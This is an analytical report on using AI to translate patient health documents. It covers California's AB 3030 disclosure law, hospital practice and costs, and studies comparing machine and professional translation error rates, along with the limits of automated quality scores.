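California has also tried a third approach, which is to require disclosure rather than review by a translator or a performance standard. Under the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), in effect since 1 January 2025, a hospital, clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's health must say so in the message and explain how to reach a human. It can leave both out if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message.

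A hospital can comply with a disclosure law while sending out bad translations, because the law doesn't require anyone to check the text or the software to meet a standard. Patients must decide how far to trust what they receive. *AB 3030* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, describes the aim as letting patients apply "an appropriate degree of skepticism". Its example is an AI assistant that tells an elderly patient to swallow thirty Tylenol tablets, which many readers would notice is wrong. They would be much less likely to notice an error reported in Farrell's *Harnessing Generative AI to Improve Patient Communication and Reduce Disparities* (2025). In a test at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Google Translate turned "hold the kidney medicine" into "continue the medicine" in Russian. The Russian instruction sounds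 sensible, so even a patient who had read the warning would probably follow it.

The required instructions for reaching a human are probably more useful than the warning, but the law does not require that person to speak the patient's language. It also does not specify what language the warning must be in.

It is also unclear whether AB 3030 applies to translation, since neither the law nor the committee's analysis mentions translation. The law's wording suggests that it does. It defines generative AI as AI that can generate "derived synthetic content", including text, and a Vietnamese discharge sheet from a large language model is a written communication about the patient's health. A hospital could argue that the doctor wrote the message and the software only converted it. The committee's reasoning gives this argument some support, because the committee was concerned about directions that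 no health professional had helped to write. Given this uncertainty, a cautious hospital would add the notice.

If AB 3030 does apply, it requires a different reviewer than the federal rule does. It accepts only a person licensed or certified under the state's code for health professions, and translators usually are not.

| Who has checked the AI-translated discharge sheet | Meets the federal rule? | Needs the California notice? |
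|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | Yes |
| A qualified translator with no health licence | Yes | Yes |
| A licensed nurse who reads the language but hasn't shown the hospital that she can translate | No | No |
| A licensed nurse who is also a qualified translator | Yes | No |

*Assuming that AB 3030 covers translation.*

For safety, the requirements in the two middle rows should be reversed. A sheet corrected by a professional translator must carry the notice, but one glanced over by a nurse whose language skills are untested need not. An earlier draft of the law kept the notice after a clinician's review and had it mention the review. The final law drops the notice in that case, which gives hospitals a reason to have clinicians check AI messages and is sensible for messages in English.

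### What hospitals use AI for, and what it costs

Hospitals and insurers told Haynes they were starting AI translation with pre-visit instructions, reminders about preventive care, educational leaflets and notes for patients after discharge. Five of the six organisations in the case studies have people check the AI drafts. At the sixth, the clinic network Aliados Health, staff still translate by hand while a committee decides which tools to allow. The insurer, Health Plan of San Joaquin, does not use AI for interpreting. Its director of health equity worried that quality "will not have enough of a voice" if cost and speed became the focus.

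Haynes gives typical prices of $0.10 to $0.30 a word for translating documents and $2 to $5 a minute for interpreting by phone. At those rates, a 500-word discharge sheet costs $50 to $150 to translate, and a ten-minute call in which an interpreter reads it aloud costs $20 to $50. The call is cheaper and available immediately, which may help explain why so many patients go home without a translation. Haynes also reports a claim that AI can cut costs by 50–70%, but that claim comes from an article by No Barrier, which sells AI interpreting.

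At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, where about 70% of patients speak Spanish, interpreters used to spend around two hours translating the papers for each discharge, so they managed about four a day. They now correct machine drafts from Jaide Health, a start-up, in five to ten minutes each. Even at ten minutes each, an interpreter could in principle check nearly 50 in an eight-hour day. Because machine drafts let interpreters review papers for far more patients, the case for dropping human review is weaker, at least in Spanish.

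Interpreters rated more than 99% of the Spanish summaries "medically acceptable", but Jaide, which sells the product, ran that evaluation. Also, a time of five minutes doesn't show how carefully the interpreters checked each draft.

Contra Costa Health, a county system east of San Francisco Bay, has 11 full-time interpreters for more than a dozen languages, including Khmu and Mayan, and coverage is worst at night. Staff described patients in the emergency room and in labour whose languages even an outside phone service couldn't cover. County policy requires a human to validate anything clinical, although clinicians have some discretion in emergencies. Under this policy, AI saves translators time but does little for patients whose language has no translator. Asian Health Services in Oakland, which serves patients in 14 languages, found that AI's accuracy was uneven in the less common ones.

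Hospitals can provide more translated discharge instructions without dropping review. Farrell reports that the share of patients at UCSF's hospitals who received these instructions in their preferred language rose from 3% in autumn 2023 to 21% by summer 2024, after a project led by first-year medical students. Farrell doesn't credit AI with the rise. The improvement was large for a student project, but about four in five patients still didn't receive instructions in their preferred language.

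### Sorting documents by risk

The federal triggers divide text into two classes, based on whether a translator must check it. Haynes suggests that policymakers consider three classes instead, and illustrates them with a hypothetical table.

A human handles the first class, which includes consent to surgery and conversations about the end of life. In the second, AI writes a draft and a human reviews it, as with discharge instructions for heart failure or a sheet on preparing for a colonoscopy. AI alone handles the third, which includes appointment reminders, directions to the radiology department, flu clinic announcements and non-urgent online messages.

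"AI alone" is a slightly misleading name, because it still relies on human review. Haynes allows it because a person can validate a standard text once and the hospital can then reuse it. Online messages don't fit that reasoning, because a clinician writes each one individually, and the answer to a non-urgent question can easily contain a dose. Discharge papers are also hard to place. Haynes calls "postdischarge patient notes" a low-risk use in the summary, but the table puts discharge instructions for complex conditions in the middle class, so somebody has to decide whether a particular patient's pneumonia, for example, is complex.

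Who decides which documents are vital or critical varies. The state lists them for Medi-Cal plans, while each state department identifies its own. Hospitals mostly decide for themselves because federal rules don't clearly define what is "critical", the civil rights lawyer Deeana Jang told Haynes. The start-up Opalite Health uses a system that automatically flags medium- and high-risk content for human review. A hospital that sorts its own documents also pays for the review, so it has a reason to classify doubtful ones as less critical.

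The same reminder can therefore fall into different classes. "Your appointment is on Tuesday" needs a qualified translator if a Medi-Cal plan sends it, but Haynes's table would leave it to AI. AB 3030 excludes appointment scheduling. AB 1979, a 2026 state bill, proposed to bar AI from independently doing clinical work that requires a licence. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), which covers the July version of the bill, lists reminders among the uses the bill would not prohibit.

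A colonoscopy reminder might end with "Stop taking your blood thinner five days before." The whole message should then get human review, because Haynes's table requires it for instructions on preparing for the procedure. But a hospital that sorts by type of document will class the message as a reminder and send it unchecked. The hospital could prevent this by classifying each message by its most dangerous line, but then a person or a program would have to read every message before it goes out.

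In a hypothetical example, a hospital sends 10,000 translated reminders a month. Of these, 200 contain a medical instruction, and 5% of unreviewed translations of such instructions have a critical error. If the hospital chooses what to review by message type and exempts reminders, all 200 go out unchecked and ten patients a month receive a critical error. If a program instead flags 95% of the 200 for review, ten go out unchecked and a patient receives a critical error about once every two months. Translators would check the 190 flagged messages and any false alarms, rather than all 10,000.

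Sorting by content could work well, but only if the program catches 95%, and someone would have to test that. A human-review requirement that relies on automatic sorting therefore needs a performance standard for the sorting. Testing the sorting should be easier than testing translations. The program can look for drug names and instructions in the English original, so the same test would serve every language.

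### Who answers for a mistake

Elaine Khoong, a UCSF doctor who studies machine translation, asked in Farrell's article, "Who's responsible if there's a bad translation?" Farrell reports that companies such as Epic, which makes patient-record software, are unlikely to build in automatic translation until there are clear policies on liability.

A clinician in the Aliados network told Haynes, "If you sign it, it's your responsibility." That rule works for an English note drafted by AI, because the doctor can read it before signing. But most doctors can't read a Hmong discharge sheet, so they would be taking responsibility for a text they can't check, and would sensibly want a translator to look at it first. Aliados's committee is meant to clarify liability as well as choose the tools. Haynes reports no court case that settles who is liable.

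Neither Haynes nor Farrell quotes anyone who worries about being sued over a sheet left in English. If hospitals fear only translation mistakes, many might keep human reviewers, or keep handing out sheets in English, even after regulators allowed them to use a system that had passed a test. Regulators could respond by protecting hospitals that use an approved system, but California's legislators may object. An early version of AB 3030 would have protected health professionals from licensing penalties for failing to disclose their use of AI. The committee had this protection removed, arguing that it would encourage adoption "at the cost of patient safety".

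## Seattle Children's comparison of AI and professional translation

In a study published in September 2025, Martos and colleagues at Seattle Children's Hospital tested AI translation more carefully than the California pilots had. They had a Microsoft system and professional translators each translate discharge instructions that the hospital had given to families. Other translators then scored the translations without knowing which ones were AI-generated. The AI translations were almost as good as the professional ones in Spanish but clearly worse in Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Nearly every Somali AI translation contained an error that could affect the patient's care.

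### The documents and the software

The 34 instructions dated from May 2023 to May 2024 and were 76 to 1,177 words long, with a median of 243. The team skipped repeated diagnoses to get a varied set and left out pre-filled parts such as the hospital's phone numbers. Most earlier studies used standard, edited texts, which are easier to translate than what hospitals hand out.

However, 27 of the 34 consisted entirely of template text, and clinicians had written only six from scratch. The sample therefore contains little text written for individual patients, the kind for which the shortage of translations is worst.

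The hospital had first tried two Microsoft products, a dedicated translation system (Azure AI Translator) and a large language model (Azure OpenAI). Its language staff preferred the dedicated system after seeing two translated instructions per language. The managers responsible for clinical software also strongly preferred it because they feared that a language model would hallucinate. The study left out the language model for these fairly weak reasons, so it doesn't show how well one would have done.

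The team then tried to improve the system by giving it 1,917 Spanish, 433 Vietnamese and 216 Chinese leaflets that the hospital's translators had approved. Bilingual staff compared the output before and after and found that only the Vietnamese had improved, so the team used the customised version for Vietnamese and the standard one for the other languages. Microsoft did not offer customisation for Somali.

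### How the translators scored the results

The team divided the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. For each language, two professional translators who had not produced the translations practised together on six sets of instructions, then each scored about half the sections. The same person always scored both versions of an instruction, so a strict scorer would have marked down both the software's translation and the professional's.

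The Seattle Children's study rated translations on four scales from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Fluency covers grammar, vocabulary and clarity. Adequacy is whether the text is accurate, complete and right for the context. Meaning is whether it keeps the substance of the original, including its connotations. Error severity is the probable effect of any mistakes on the patient's care. When a translator was unsure, two paediatricians decided.

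| Severity score | Expected effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harms the patient | A feeding tube that parents must check before each feeding became a "test tube" |
| 2 | Impairs care | "Changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry" |
| 3 | Delays care | "Limping", a reason to call the cardiologist, became unintelligible |
| 4 | Unclear effect | "Lethargy", a reason to call the doctor, became "excessive sleeping" |
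| 5 | No effect | "On-call" disappeared from a line giving a doctor's phone number |

Martos and colleagues count scores of 1 to 3 as clinically important errors. The scores are predictions, and some are debatable. A parent who feeds a child through a tube every day would probably realize that "test tube" is wrong. "Excessive sleeping" sounds reasonable, but a parent who relies on it might not call about a baby who is awake and limp.

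### Results by language

In each cell below, the professional translators' result comes first and the software's second.

| | Spanish | Simplified Chinese | Vietnamese | Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 4.20 / 3.82 | 3.91 / 3.02 | 3.70 / 3.01 | 3.79 / 2.08 |
| Adequacy | 4.70 / 4.61 | 4.72 / 4.23 | 4.36 / 3.82 | 4.45 / 2.59 |
| Meaning | 4.54 / 4.46 | 4.26 / 3.31 | 4.03 / 3.45 | 4.28 / 2.31 |
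| Error severity | 4.69 / 4.66 | 4.35 / 3.45 | 4.42 / 3.59 | 4.47 / 2.43 |
| Sections with a clinically important error | 7% / 7% | 20% / 52% | 14% / 41% | 13% / 92% |
| Whole instructions with at least one | 12% / 24% | 59% / 88% | 38% / 82% | 32% / 97% |

The noninferiority margin was 0.2 points. The AI translations into Spanish met this margin for adequacy (gap 0.08, interval −0.02 to 0.19) and error severity (gap 0.03, interval −0.09 to 0.14), but not for fluency (interval 0.23 to 0.53).

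The Spanish interval for meaning ran from −0.04 to 0.20, just touching the margin. Martos and colleagues overstate this result by calling the software "inferior in meaning". The test was inconclusive because the interval also includes zero, so the software may have been exactly as good.

For the other three languages, the whole interval lay beyond the 0.2 margin on every scale, so the software was clearly worse. In Somali, the gaps were between 1.7 and 2.1 points, and the average severity score was 2.43, between "impairs care" and "delays care".

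The Spanish results depend on whether errors are counted by section or by instruction sheet. The software and the professionals each had ten sections with a clinically important error, but the software's were spread over eight sheets and the professionals' over four. Twice as many families would therefore have received a sheet with such an error from the software. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 34 sheets the study could easily have missed a real difference. A regulator that sets an error limit would have to specify whether it applies to sections or sheets.

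The Chinese results are a little surprising, because software has far more Chinese text than Somali text to learn from. Martos and colleagues note that machine translation tends to do worse between languages with very different grammar. The Chinese scorers also found important errors in 59% of the professionals' sheets, the highest share of any language, so they may have been stricter. Each language had its own scorers, so comparisons between languages are less reliable than comparisons within one.

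### Professional translators make errors too

Between 12% and 59% of the professionally translated sheets contained at least one clinically important error. If a performance standard allowed no such errors, these professionals would have failed it in all four languages. The rates suggest that a qualified reviewer will miss some mistakes, although reviewing a draft is a different task from translating from scratch.

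Some of these errors may be differences of opinion. Only one translator scored each section, so we don't know how many of the errors a second translator would have confirmed. Professional translations may also involve AI. For *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues ordered reference translations from a certified agency in Australia and learned that the Arabic one had started as an AI draft, which the international standard for translation services permits. Martos and colleagues bought their professional translations from an outside company and don't discuss how it produced them.

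The error rates can replace some of the invented numbers in the model from the first section. When almost no patients receive a reviewed translation, dropping review does less harm than keeping it if a faulty sheet does less than 1/*p* times the harm of an English sheet, where *p* is the share of translated sheets with a critical error. For Spanish, *p* is 24%, so the limit is about four times. The limit is about 1.1 to 1.2 times for Chinese and Vietnamese, and barely above 1 for Somali.

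Sending out this system's unreviewed Somali translations would be justified only if a faulty Somali sheet were hardly any worse than an English one, which is hard to believe when nine sections out of ten contain errors. Sending out the unreviewed Spanish translations is reasonable if English sheets do substantial harm, but Martos and colleagues did not measure that harm. In the UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong also calls for a comparison with English-only instructions.

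### What expert ratings leave out

One asthma plan in the study said that a child in the "yellow zone", who feels unwell, needs rescue medicine as well as the usual medicines. The translation kept the words about feeling unwell but dropped the instruction. The scorer, a translator who could see the English, gave the translation a 1. A parent who couldn't see the English would have had no reason to think that anything was missing.

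Ratings can also exaggerate a problem, since readers use context to understand clumsy sentences. Martos and colleagues did not test what families understood or how they acted. They warn against assuming how families would weigh quality against speed.

This gap is common. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Systems for Language Translation of Health Information* (Elliott, Guitard and colleagues, 2026) found 19 studies that tested AI translation of health information for patients. One of the studies involved members of the public, and none involved patients.

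The blinding may also have been imperfect. Martos and colleagues acknowledge that awkward phrasing could have helped evaluators recognize the software's translations, which might have lowered its scores. Their results apply only to one version of one product at a children's hospital. Other studies have tested other software, including language models, but few compared it with human translators as carefully.

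### Earlier tests, from 2019 to 2024

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, ran 100 emergency discharge instructions through Google Translate. Bilingual translators translated the results back into English, and clinicians judged each of the 647 sentences. The translations were accurate for 92% of sentences in Spanish and 81% in Chinese. The clinicians saw potential for significant harm in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese.

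Those percentages look small partly because they count sentences. They amount to 15 Spanish and 50 Chinese sentences in 100 sheets, so up to 15% of the Spanish sheets and 50% of the Chinese sheets could have contained a harmful error. The rates were higher for sentences about medicines, at 6% in Spanish and 16% in Chinese. The instruction to hold the kidney medicine was reversed in Chinese, as it was in Google Translate's Russian version in the UCSF test.

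Many translation errors came from mistakes in the English text. One clinician had typed "low back stain" for "low back strain", and the software translated "stain". A spelling or grammar mistake in the English multiplied the odds of an inaccurate translation by 2.6 in both languages. Hospitals could prevent some of these errors without a translator by checking the English first.

In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira and colleagues (2021) asked 20 bilingual volunteers with no medical or translation background to read 20 translated statements and explain them in English. The translations kept the original meaning 94% of the time in Spanish, 90% in Tagalog, 82.5% in Korean, 82% in Chinese, 77.5% in Vietnamese, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. Only two people rated the Armenian translations, so the true rate for Armenian could plausibly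 be anywhere from 38% to 71%.

The Armenian translation changed "ibuprofen" to "anti-tank missile" in instructions for treating pain, an error no patient would act on. A Chinese translation error was more dangerous because it changed "Coumadin", the name of a blood thinner, to "soybean". The English text told patients that their Coumadin level was too high and that they should stop taking it. A patient reading the Chinese version might well stop eating soybeans and keep taking the blood thinner.

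*Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared both tools with professional translators, using 20 standardised instructions and the same four scales as the Seattle study. ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate scored about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese. In Haitian Creole, the raters found potentially significant errors in 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations, 23.3% of Google's and 8.3% of the professionals'. The raters chose the professional translation as their favourite of the three Spanish versions only 15% of the time.

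Language models were not always better than the older tools. In *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (2024), which used urology patient instructions, ChatGPT mistranslated 24.2% of Vietnamese sentences and Google Translate mistranslated 10.6%. ChatGPT did much better than Google Translate in Spanish, and both did poorly in Russian.

### Language models on patient instructions

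Tests published since 2025 are more favourable, especially in Spanish. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency discharge instructions. Both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, ChatGPT-4 translated about 89% accurately and Google Translate about 80%, according to *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting. At most 6% of the full instruction sets had potential for clinical harm.

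That 6% is lower than the 12% that Martos and colleagues found for professional translators in Spanish, but the difference doesn't show that ChatGPT-4 is better than professionals. The two teams used different documents and definitions of harm, and the Seattle definition included errors that would only delay care. An absolute limit on errors would mean little unless the regulator also specified the rating scale and trained the people who apply it.

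In *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish*, Ray, Kats and colleagues (2025) used a more detailed scoring system called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). According to Lopez and colleagues, the evaluator assesses accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and suitability for the region, and grades each error as minor, major or critical. The errors determine an overall score, with 100 as the best.

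In one common version, a minor error adds 1 penalty point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. The evaluator divides the total by the number of words, multiplies by 100 and subtracts the result from 100. A 250-word sheet with five minor errors scores 98, and one with a single critical error scores 90.

Ray and colleagues had three professional translators score GPT-4o and professional translations of 20 sets of personalised instructions from a children's clinic or ward. The average scores differed by 1.6 points (90% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.5), well within the preset margin of 5 points in either direction, so the two methods counted as equivalent. GPT-4o's translations contained fewer mistranslations than the professionals', and the raters preferred them 52% of the time.

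The margin was generous, however. Under the common weights, a 5-point difference could mean one extra critical error in every two 250-word sheets. Even the 2.5 points at the top of the interval could mean either one extra critical error in every four sheets or about six extra minor errors in each sheet, and an average score can't show which.

Lopez and colleagues consider both MQM and the four-scale method too slow for everyday monitoring. They suggest that translators score a sample every month or so and that hospitals rely on automated scores in between.

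*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, on 100 randomly chosen instructions that clinicians had typed for individual patients, a kind of text that was scarce in the Seattle study. Two doctors and two medical interpreters gave the translations average scores between 4.8 and 5.0. One reviewer marked down a single translation over the Spanish term for "concussion", but the team judged the term acceptable on a second look.

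Finding no confirmed failures in 100 translated sheets is impressive, but a true failure rate of about 3% could produce that result by chance. At a hospital that discharges 5,000 Spanish speakers a year, that rate would mean 150 faulty sheets. The team did not score professional translations for comparison.

*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a conference abstract from May 2026, compared ChatGPT-4o and Google Translate with professional translators. Medical interpreters scored translations of 53 real instructions, spelling mistakes included, into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Simplified Chinese. Both tools were noninferior to professionals on adequacy, meaning and error severity in all three languages. They were inferior on fluency in Spanish and Portuguese but not in Chinese. The raters often mistook machine translations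 for professional ones.

The abstract's result for Chinese contradicts the one from Seattle. The abstract's wider margin, 0.5 points instead of 0.2, doesn't explain the difference, because the Seattle software would have failed in Chinese on all four scales even with a margin of 0.5. Better software is one likely reason. Another is that the professionals in the abstract were interpreters, who work mainly with speech, so the software may have had an easier standard to meet.

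None of these favourable results is for a low-resource language. *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025), the post-editing experiment described in a later section, included GPT-4o translations into Somali.

### Newer models and less common languages

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so most of these results describe software that is more than two years old. The newest models that human raters have scored on text for patients appear to be those in *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026, the researchers had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini 3 series translate five breast-scan reports into Arabic that patients could understand. Fifty radiologists, nearly all native Arabic speakers, gave Gemini an average of 3.73 out of 5, DeepSeek 3.54 and GPT-5 3.03.

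These scores are lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in Spanish, but they don't show that newer models are worse. The models also had to simplify the reports, scan reports are more technical than discharge instructions, and radiologists may be strict raters. Without a professional translation for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether 3.73 is poor or about what a human translator would score. In a separate check, none of the 15 translations confused the left and right breast.

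Scales of this kind may not measure each quality separately. The radiologists scored eight qualities, including completeness, grammar and safe wording, but the scores rose and fell together almost perfectly. Alarifi and colleagues conclude that the eight questions mostly measured one overall impression. If the same happens with the error-severity scale, a fluent translation could get a good safety score partly because it reads well.

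Two other studies from 2026 cover less common languages, but the translated text was medical material for testing AI systems, not instructions for patients. In *HealMed* (2026), experts rated 1,000 machine-translated items in each of eight languages. Accuracy averaged 4.72 out of 5 and was lowest for Swahili. The experts changed 4.8% of the words overall, ranging from 1.0% in Spanish to 12.1% in German, where formatting repairs raised the figure.

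*Labadain-MedQA* (2026) covers Tetun, a language of East Timor with very little digital text. Across 100 documents, human translations averaged 4.53 for medical accuracy and 4.33 for fluency, while a language model's averaged 4.18 and 3.86. Neither result would meet the Seattle margin, but the gaps are far smaller than those of 1.7 points or more in Somali. The texts and raters were different, so this is only weak evidence that language models have narrowed the gap in low-resource languages.

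## The eight-language test of frontier models by automated scores

In March 2026, Anyaegbuna and colleagues reported a test of newer language models in more languages, scored by software instead of translators. Four of the strongest models of late 2025 translated 22 patient leaflets into eight languages. All four scored highly, and about as well in Tagalog and Haitian Creole as in Spanish. If the scores are reliable, these models could already help some patients whose languages have few translators. But the scores can easily miss a dangerous error, and the team doesn't think its results justify dropping human review.

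The models were GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro from Google and Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI. They translated 11 vaccine information sheets from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and 11 cancer leaflets from the American Cancer Society. The team chose these leaflets because they already had professional translations in all eight languages, so they are among the documents that least need machine translation.

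Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese counted as high-resource languages, Korean and Arabic as medium-resource, and Tagalog and Haitian Creole as low-resource. Vietnamese only just qualified as high-resource, with 1.08% of Common Crawl, but that is still about 135 times as much text as Tagalog has.

The models completed 702 of the 704 translations. Kimi K2's content filter blocked the other two, probably because of words for anatomy or disease. A hospital would notice this kind of failure most when translating leaflets on subjects like cervical cancer or sexually transmitted infections.

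### How software scores a translation

In back-translation, a model translates the English leaflet into a language such as Haitian Creole, and a model that hasn't seen the original translates the result back into English. Comparing the two English texts doesn't require anyone who reads Haitian Creole. But the comparison covers both translations at once, so a mistake in the second makes a good first translation look bad, and a clever guess in the second can hide mistakes in the first.

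Anyaegbuna and colleagues mainly used three scores to compare texts. BLEU rates two texts from 0 to 100 based on the words and short runs of words they share. Harmless rewording lowers the score. For example, "Take medication twice daily" and "Take medicine two times each day" mean the same but share only one word.

LaBSE is meant to compare meaning. It turns each text into a long list of numbers and scores how similar the lists are, with 1 as a perfect match. The team treats a score above 0.90 as high preservation of meaning and a difference of 0.05 as meaningful.

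COMET estimates how highly a human rater would score a translation, using the English original, the translation and a professional translation of the same text. The best score is again 1.

### The five checks

The team began with back-translation, using the same model in both directions. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.987 on LaBSE, GPT-5.1 0.957, Kimi K2 0.940 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.921. The professional translations, back-translated by the same models, averaged 0.928 to 0.942. This test favors literal translations, which return to English almost unchanged, over those that replace an English phrase with a more natural one. Claude's higher score is therefore not evidence that it translates better than professionals.

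Next, the team compared the models' translations directly with the professional ones. The four models' average COMET scores ranged only from 0.871 to 0.876, and Anyaegbuna and colleagues conclude that the models "approached professional quality". That conclusion is hard to judge because the team did not test how a second professional translation would score against the first.

Using one model to translate in both directions could also hide errors. Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues report in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (2025) that Google Translate repeatedly turned "antibiotic" into the word for "insecticide" in Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea. A model that has learned this wrong pairing may translate the Tigrinya word back into "antibiotic", leaving no sign of the error in the English.

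Anyaegbuna and colleagues therefore had other models do the back-translation. Across 1,550 pairs, the average LaBSE score fell by only 0.0009. Scores for Claude's translations fell the most, by 0.011, while scores for Kimi K2's and Gemini's rose slightly. This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on a quirk of one model, but it doesn't rule out a wrong pairing that several models have learned.

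The team then compared the models' translations with one another, without back-translation. The average LaBSE score over 1,047 comparisons was 0.946. Agreement was highest in Arabic (0.973) and lowest in Haitian Creole (0.934).

Finally, the team checked whether English words left in the translations raised the scores. A Tagalog leaflet that keeps "chemotherapy" will match the English well, whether or not the patient knows the word. The team used a list of 213 English medical terms. The Tagalog translations kept 68% of those that came up, compared with 24% in Haitian Creole and 17% in Russian. For the two low-resource languages together, the team found no correlation between keeping English terms and scoring well (0.018, where 0 means no relationship).

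That figure includes two opposite results. In Haitian Creole, translations that kept more English terms scored lower (−0.38). In Tagalog they scored slightly higher (0.19), as the team had feared, although this could be chance. The check also can't show whether English terms raise the scores of Tagalog translations in general, because it only compares translations that keep more terms with translations that keep fewer. Medical Tagalog uses many English words, so keeping them may be right. Anyaegbuna and colleagues don't report how many the professional translators kept, which would have helped to show whether it is.

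| Check | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation by the same model (LaBSE) | 0.948 | 0.952 |
| Comparison with professional translations (COMET) | 0.879 | 0.837 |
| Back-translation by another model (LaBSE) | 0.945 | 0.948 |
| Agreement between models (LaBSE) | 0.945 | 0.937 |
| English medical terms kept | 20.5% | 46.3% |

### Whether low-resource languages did as well

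The main finding comes from the first row of the table. Anyaegbuna and colleagues do not label the two averages, but their scores for individual languages show that the low-resource pair had the higher average. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). If the two groups were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in fifteen.

The team points out that this result does not demonstrate equivalence, which would need a noninferiority test, but in the discussion the team less carefully calls the performance in Haitian Creole "equivalent". With a margin of 0.05, the low-resource languages would almost certainly have passed such a test, since a rough calculation from the published spread of scores puts the true gap below 0.02 in either direction. But passing would not have established that the translations were similarly safe, because nobody has shown how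 many dangerous errors a LaBSE difference of 0.05 represents.

On COMET, by contrast, the low-resource languages averaged 0.837 and the high-resource ones 0.879, a gap far too large to be chance. The low-resource translations may have been worse, or COMET may be less accurate at scoring these languages. Unbabel's *wmt22-comet-da*, the documentation for one public version, lists Filipino, the standard form of Tagalog, among the languages covered. It does not list Haitian Creole, and Unbabel warns that results for unlisted languages are unreliable. Anyaegbuna and colleagues don't say which version they used. If it had the same limitation, the Haitian Creole scores, which make up half of the low-resource result, are suspect.

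Agreement between models was 0.937 for low-resource languages and 0.945 for high-resource languages, but this gap is weaker evidence than the team's highly significant result suggests. That result comes from a test across all three language groups, and the medium-resource languages stood out most, at 0.956. The team did not test the low-resource languages against the high-resource ones alone, and the gap of 0.008 is well below the 0.05 it considers meaningful.

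BLEU scores don't resolve the disagreement. Anyaegbuna and colleagues write that translations into low-resource languages also matched professional translations less closely on this measure, but their figures by language average 40.5 for the low-resource pair and 38.3 for the high-resource group. Chinese lowers the high-resource average with a score of 15.5. They attribute this score to the mismatch between Chinese characters and English words, but both texts in this comparison are in Chinese. A more likely cause is that Chinese is written without spaces, which can cause errors in software that counts words.

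So the scores do not establish that Haitian Creole translations are as good as Spanish ones, or show how much worse they are. Testing more leaflets would not help much, because automated scores are least informative when most translations are decent. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared several scores with expert judgement on ancient Greek medical writing and found that the scores could distinguish terrible translations from good ones, but not good ones from each other.

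### How "take" and "do not take" can score alike

Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may miss invented doses and reversed instructions, such as "take" instead of "do not take". To see why, suppose a program describes each sentence with just three numbers: how much it concerns medicine, how much it concerns food, and whether it tells the reader to do something (1) or not to do it (−1).

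| Sentence | Medicine | Food | Do or don't | Similarity to the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the tablet with food | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Have your medicine at mealtimes | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Do not take the tablet with food | 9 | 4 | −1 | 0.980 |

*Invented numbers.*

To compare two sentences, the program multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and divides by the lengths of the two lists (the length is the square root of the sum of the squares). For the first and last sentences, this gives

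(9 × 9 + 4 × 4 + 1 × (−1)) / (√98 × √98) = 96/98 ≈ 0.980.

The opposite instruction scores higher than the faithful rewording because the two opposite sentences share a topic and nearly all their words. The same thing happens in real programs, although they use hundreds of numbers and no single one stands for "not".

Cao (2025) gives a real example in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*. Nine programs of this type compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. The paraphrase scored 0.82 to 0.95 and the negation 0.93 to 0.97. The negation scored higher than the paraphrase in eight programs and tied with it in the ninth.

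LaBSE was not among the nine, but there is good reason to expect similar trouble with it. *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (2020), which introduced LaBSE, reported that it did worse than other programs at matching human ratings of how similar two English sentences are. Its developers suspected that it was good at recognising equivalent sentences but not at distinguishing finer degrees of overlap.

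*Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) tested LaBSE on correct and deliberately faulty translations between English and Greek. LaBSE scored the correct translation higher about 88% of the time, but by an average of only 0.028. The margin was 0.048 when a number was changed and 0.019 when a word was replaced by its opposite. All three margins are below 0.05, the smallest difference that Anyaegbuna and colleagues treat as meaningful, so a wrong dose could lower a translation's score by less than this threshold.

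A reversed instruction has a far smaller effect on the score of a whole leaflet. If a leaflet has 40 sentences, its score is the average of their scores, and one reversed instruction lowers its own sentence's score by 0.02, then the leaflet's score falls by 0.0005. If a model reversed one instruction in every Haitian Creole leaflet and none in Spanish, the resulting gap between the languages would be only an eighth of the 0.004 that the team found and rightly treated as negligible.

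Nigatu and colleagues found such reversals among Google Translate's errors. "Strict non-weight bearing" became "strict weight bearing", an instruction to stand on a leg that needs rest, and a disease described as "progressing" was translated as improving.

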